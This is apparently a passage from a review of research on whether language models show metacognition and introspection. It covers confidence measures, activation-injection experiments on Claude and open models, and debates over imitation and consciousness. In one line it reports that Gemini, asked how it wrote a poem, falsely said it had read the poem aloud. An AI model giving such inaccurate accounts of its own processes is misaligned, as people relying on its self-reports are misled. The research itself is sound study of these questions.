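In people, noise affects the evidence before they answer, so it can reduce both accuracy and confidence. Raising a model's temperature also makes its answers vary, but it adds randomness only after the model has computed its probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, the model's activations just before it are the same whether the chosen letter is right or wrong, so a measure of confidence taken at that point cannot differ between the two cases. In a longer answer, each randomly chosen word becomes part of the input and can affect both the rest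 of the answer and the model's confidence in it. Small changes to the question, such as reordering the options, are a better substitute for human noise because they alter the evidence.

Studies have not handled sampling temperature consistently. Ackerman used temperature 0 for some models, but sampled three others repeatedly at temperature 1 and took the most common answer. Models' answers in reasoning mode hardly varied even at temperature 1, which left little difference in uncertainty for his analysis to detect.

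### When the judgement takes place

When people are asked to predict whether they can solve a problem, an experimenter can stop them from solving it first by limiting their time. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models may solve it first anyway. Requiring a one-token reply prevents this, but if users normally get the version that reasons first, the experimenter may be testing a system that nobody uses. The experimenter can avoid this problem by testing both versions and keeping the results separate.

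Response time also loses its usual meaning. A person's long hesitation often signals doubt. The closest equivalent in a model is a long chain of reasoning, which an observer can measure by counting the words and which the model may be worse at measuring. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Marjanović and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 could not detect how long its own reasoning was. In another study they cite, smaller models trained to imitate R1 did carry a reliable internal estimate of how far they had got in their reasoning.

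### Whether useful confidence is enough

Even if a model passed a test with all these repairs, researchers would disagree about whether it had shown metacognition. On the functional view, a model shows metacognition if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean describe their approach as "strictly instrumental and outcome-oriented". Informative confidence ratings help a radiologist decide which of a program's findings to check, whatever process produced the ratings. Researchers also take this view of animals when they treat a rat's willingness to wait for food as a sign of confidence. Steyvers and Peters compare this measure with token probabilities.

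But even a purely practical user has some reason to care about the process, because the score alone isn't enough to predict how a model will do when the questions change. Suppose two models have the same AUROC, but one detects whether it has recalled a fact and the other only lowers its confidence when a name is obscure. If a new test asks for little-known facts about famous people, the second model will give many wrong answers with high confidence.

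### Whether metacognition requires a representation of one's own state

Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own representations. They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size might be very accurate, but it would not monitor the activations in this sense. Steyvers and Peters describe a similar view of people, in which confidence comes from a separate reassessment of the evidence behind a decision. They suspect that language models may not make such a reassessment unless a prompt or their architecture leads them to.

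*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, that influence must not pass through the model's earlier output, and the model must register the state internally before or while reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because that word has become the most probable. The answer would be accurate but would fail the fourth condition, because the model would not have registered its state internally.

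To make such answers less likely, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The model had to answer yes or no before naming anything, so the injection could not have produced the whole response just by making the concept's word more likely.

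Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and added a third condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on normal trials but often reported one in this condition. Even when the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably distinguish this prompt from an actual injection. Their reports may therefore have reflected only that something was unusual. The researchers could not test the Claude models. They also note that even a model that could distinguish the two might do so without representing its own state.

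Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error monitoring. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for "bread" before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations. This shows that Claude had some access to what it had been about to say, but not that it could tell whether it was right. Lindsey acknowledges that none of his experiments directly demonstrates his fourth condition.

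### Whether people meet the same standard

The strong standard may be too high even for people. Psychologists have found that people invent explanations for their own behaviour, and Koriat showed that cues shape their confidence. Carruthers argues that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. The philosopher Alex Byrne argues that a person answers "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. If they are right, a language model that judges an answer by working through the question again is doing much the same thing as people do.

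Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a definition of this kind, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. They asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. In one example at low temperature, it described its recent responses as consistent and unsurprising, and correctly answered "relatively low". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, but Lindsey's third condition excludes it because Gemini inferred the temperature from text that anyone could have read.

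The two definitions therefore classify the same response differently, and no further experiment on Gemini would settle which is right. If reading one's own output counts as metacognition, as the inferential view allows, a model can have metacognition without any privileged access to whether its answers are right. Carruthers's view still requires representation, since someone who infers that they are unsure must represent themselves as unsure. Singh and colleagues accept that the inferential standard is easier to meet, and direct their criticism at claims of a dedicated ability to inspect internal states.

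### Whether a pass could be imitation

Sceptics argue that apparent metacognition in AI systems only reproduces patterns in human writing. People write "I'm not sure" more often about obscure treaties than about the capital of France, so a system trained to predict their words will express doubt about the same topics. This would explain why confidence follows surface cues so closely, and why models trained on similar text give similar estimates of difficulty. For this reason, Ackerman considers language models' self-reports especially hard to trust, and he designed his games to avoid relying on them. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini how it had written a poem about elephants, it replied that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do.

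Imitation of the text alone can't explain the "bread" experiment or Gemma's response to steering, because the text stayed the same while the behaviour changed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) goes further and claims that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond) without explicit training in introspection. This claim is about models predicting their own behaviour, not whether their answers are correct.

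The way a system acquired an ability doesn't determine what the ability now depends on. A model may have learned to use its internal state only because that helped it imitate people, but its answers can still depend on that state. Children also learn from other people when to say "I'm not sure", and can then use the phrase to report real uncertainty.

### Why a pass would not establish consciousness

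These tests measure whether a system uses information about its own states or accuracy, not whether it has experiences. Liu and colleagues cite work suggesting that metacognition can operate without awareness, and a program that monitors its own error rate would be a clear example. Ackerman notes that some philosophers consider self-awareness necessary for consciousness, but even if they are right, a system could be self-aware without being conscious. Researchers often treat people's reports of experience as the best available marker of consciousness. The same words from a language model are much weaker evidence, because it learned them from people describing their own experiences.
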